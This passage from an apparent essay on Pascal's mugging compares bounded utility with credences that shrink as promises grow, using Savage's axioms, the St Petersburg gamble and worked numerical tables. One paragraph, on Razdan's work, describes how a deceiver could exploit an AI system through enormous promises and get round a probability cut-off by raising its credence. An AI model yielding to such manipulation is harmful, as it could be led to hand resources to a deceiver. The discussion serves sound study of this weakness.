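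The St Petersburg gamble shows why this requires a bound. Suppose utility is linear in happy days. Gamble F pays 2 days with probability ½, 4 with probability ¼, 8 with probability ⅛, and so on. Gamble G is the same except that it pays 3 days instead of 2 in the first case. The agent should prefer G, which is never worse and is better half the time. But each possibility adds one day to F's expected value, so F is better than any fixed number of days. She therefore prefers F to every prize G could pay, and by the seventh axiom she can't prefer G. A similar contradiction arises for any utility without an upper limit.

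*Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (2023) traces the result to two features of Savage's framework. There are infinitely many separate events with positive probability, and the agent must be able to rank every possible assignment of prizes to states. A theory without the second feature can allow unbounded utility. *Utility need not be bounded* revises Savage's axioms to exclude gambles like F, and reports that Jeffrey's theory also allows unbounded utility because its agent can't construct gambles at will.

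In the discussion of that post, a critic imagines someone who claims to be God and offers a gamble of this kind for $1,000. If the agent gives the claim any credence, a theory that excludes such gambles ignores something she believes. The author replies that such gambles fall outside utility theory, and that anyone who insists on ranking everything must give up other reasonable principles.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane describe one such loss. In de Finetti's theory, which permits unbounded quantities, coherence can require an agent to prefer one of two gambles that offer the same prizes with the same probabilities. They also find cases where her preferences aren't a function of probability and utility. Her choices would then be even harder to interpret, because someone who knew both her beliefs and her values still couldn't predict them.

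Savage's result proves only that some limit exists. If Pascal's limit were 10³⁰ happy days, a large enough promise would still be worth about 10¹⁴ days to him at a credence of 10⁻¹⁶, so he would hand over his wallet. To be sure of keeping it, he needs a limit of no more than 10¹⁶ days. Neither Savage's axioms nor von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives him a reason to choose that figure.

### What a bound costs

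A limit on utility conflicts with the idea that everyone counts equally. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) points out that if utility is bounded, each additional happy life can't add the same positive value. If the woman's formula applied to lives instead of days, a person added to a population of a trillion would be worth a quarter as much to her as the first person, and one added to 10 trillion would be worth less than 1% as much. She might care less about rescuing someone today because of people in a distant galaxy whom she could never affect.

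She would also be very cautious near the limit. She would prefer a guaranteed 10¹⁴ happy days to a 99% chance of 10³⁰, although the second option offers about 10 quadrillion times as many days on average. That may seem reasonable for a single person's lifespan, but it is harder to defend if the good is lives saved, because the extra lives belong to people who would get nothing from her caution.

AlexMennen thinks people really are this cautious about lives. He imagines a choice between a guaranteed civilisation of 10¹⁰⁰ happy people and a gamble with a 10% chance of 10¹⁰² happy people and a 90% chance of immediate human extinction. If utility is linear in lives, the gamble has ten times the expected utility, but he expects that almost everyone would refuse it. Defenders of linear utility can answer that this only describes a common intuition, which careful thought about large numbers should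 sometimes change. In his follow-up post, he replies that it is dangerous to ignore what we actually want in favour of an abstract principle.

In *Bounding the Long Tail*, Razdan is concerned with AI systems that a deceiver could exploit through such promises. Razdan objects that it is ad hoc to choose a utility function just to avoid the problem, and would instead have the agent ignore any outcome less probable than a serious failure of her own reasoning. This would defeat Bostrom's mugger, but the agent would no longer be maximising expected utility. And if her utility were still unbounded, a deceiver who could raise her credence in the promised outcome just above the cut-off could again get her to pay anything.

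### Two reasons for the same refusal

When someone refuses the mugger, her refusal doesn't show whether she has a bounded utility or a credence that falls with the size of the promise. Suppose one woman values happy days by the formula above, with a limit of a trillion, and always gives the mugger a credence of 10⁻¹⁶. A second woman has linear utility in happy days, and her credence is

c(N) = 10⁻¹⁶ × B ÷ (B + N).

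This has the same form as the ticket buyer's suspicion, with B in place of K. The two women value every promise equally:

| Days promised | Second woman's credence | Utility to the first woman | Expected benefit to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10³ | 10⁻¹³ |
| 10¹² | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹¹ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10¹⁸ | 10⁻²² | 10¹² | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10³⁰ | 10⁻³⁴ | 10¹² | 10⁻⁴ |

Here too, only the product of probability and utility affects the choice. A third woman who followed weighted linear utility, with a small enough weight on large prizes, would make almost the same choices as these two.

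Neither a larger promise nor moderately strong evidence can separate the first two women. If a miracle raised each woman's credence a millionfold, the expected benefit of the largest promise would rise to about 100 days for both, and both would pay.

AlexMennen's side bet does better because its prize is too small for the limit on utility to matter. Suppose the mugger has promised 10³⁰ days, and his miracles are 10¹⁷ times more likely if he will keep his word. The first woman now thinks he probably will, at odds of about 10 to 1, while the second still gives him a chance of only 10⁻¹⁷. Someone else then offers a ticket that pays $100 if the mugger keeps his promise. The first woman should pay up to about $91 for it, and the second almost nothing. This assumes that $100 is worth the same to each woman whether or not he delivers, and that both trust the seller.

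A gamble that involves no stranger can also distinguish the two women. Suppose each can choose between 10¹⁴ happy days for certain and a fair draw that she accepts gives her a 10% chance of 10³⁰ happy days and otherwise nothing. The first will take the certain days, and the second will take the draw.
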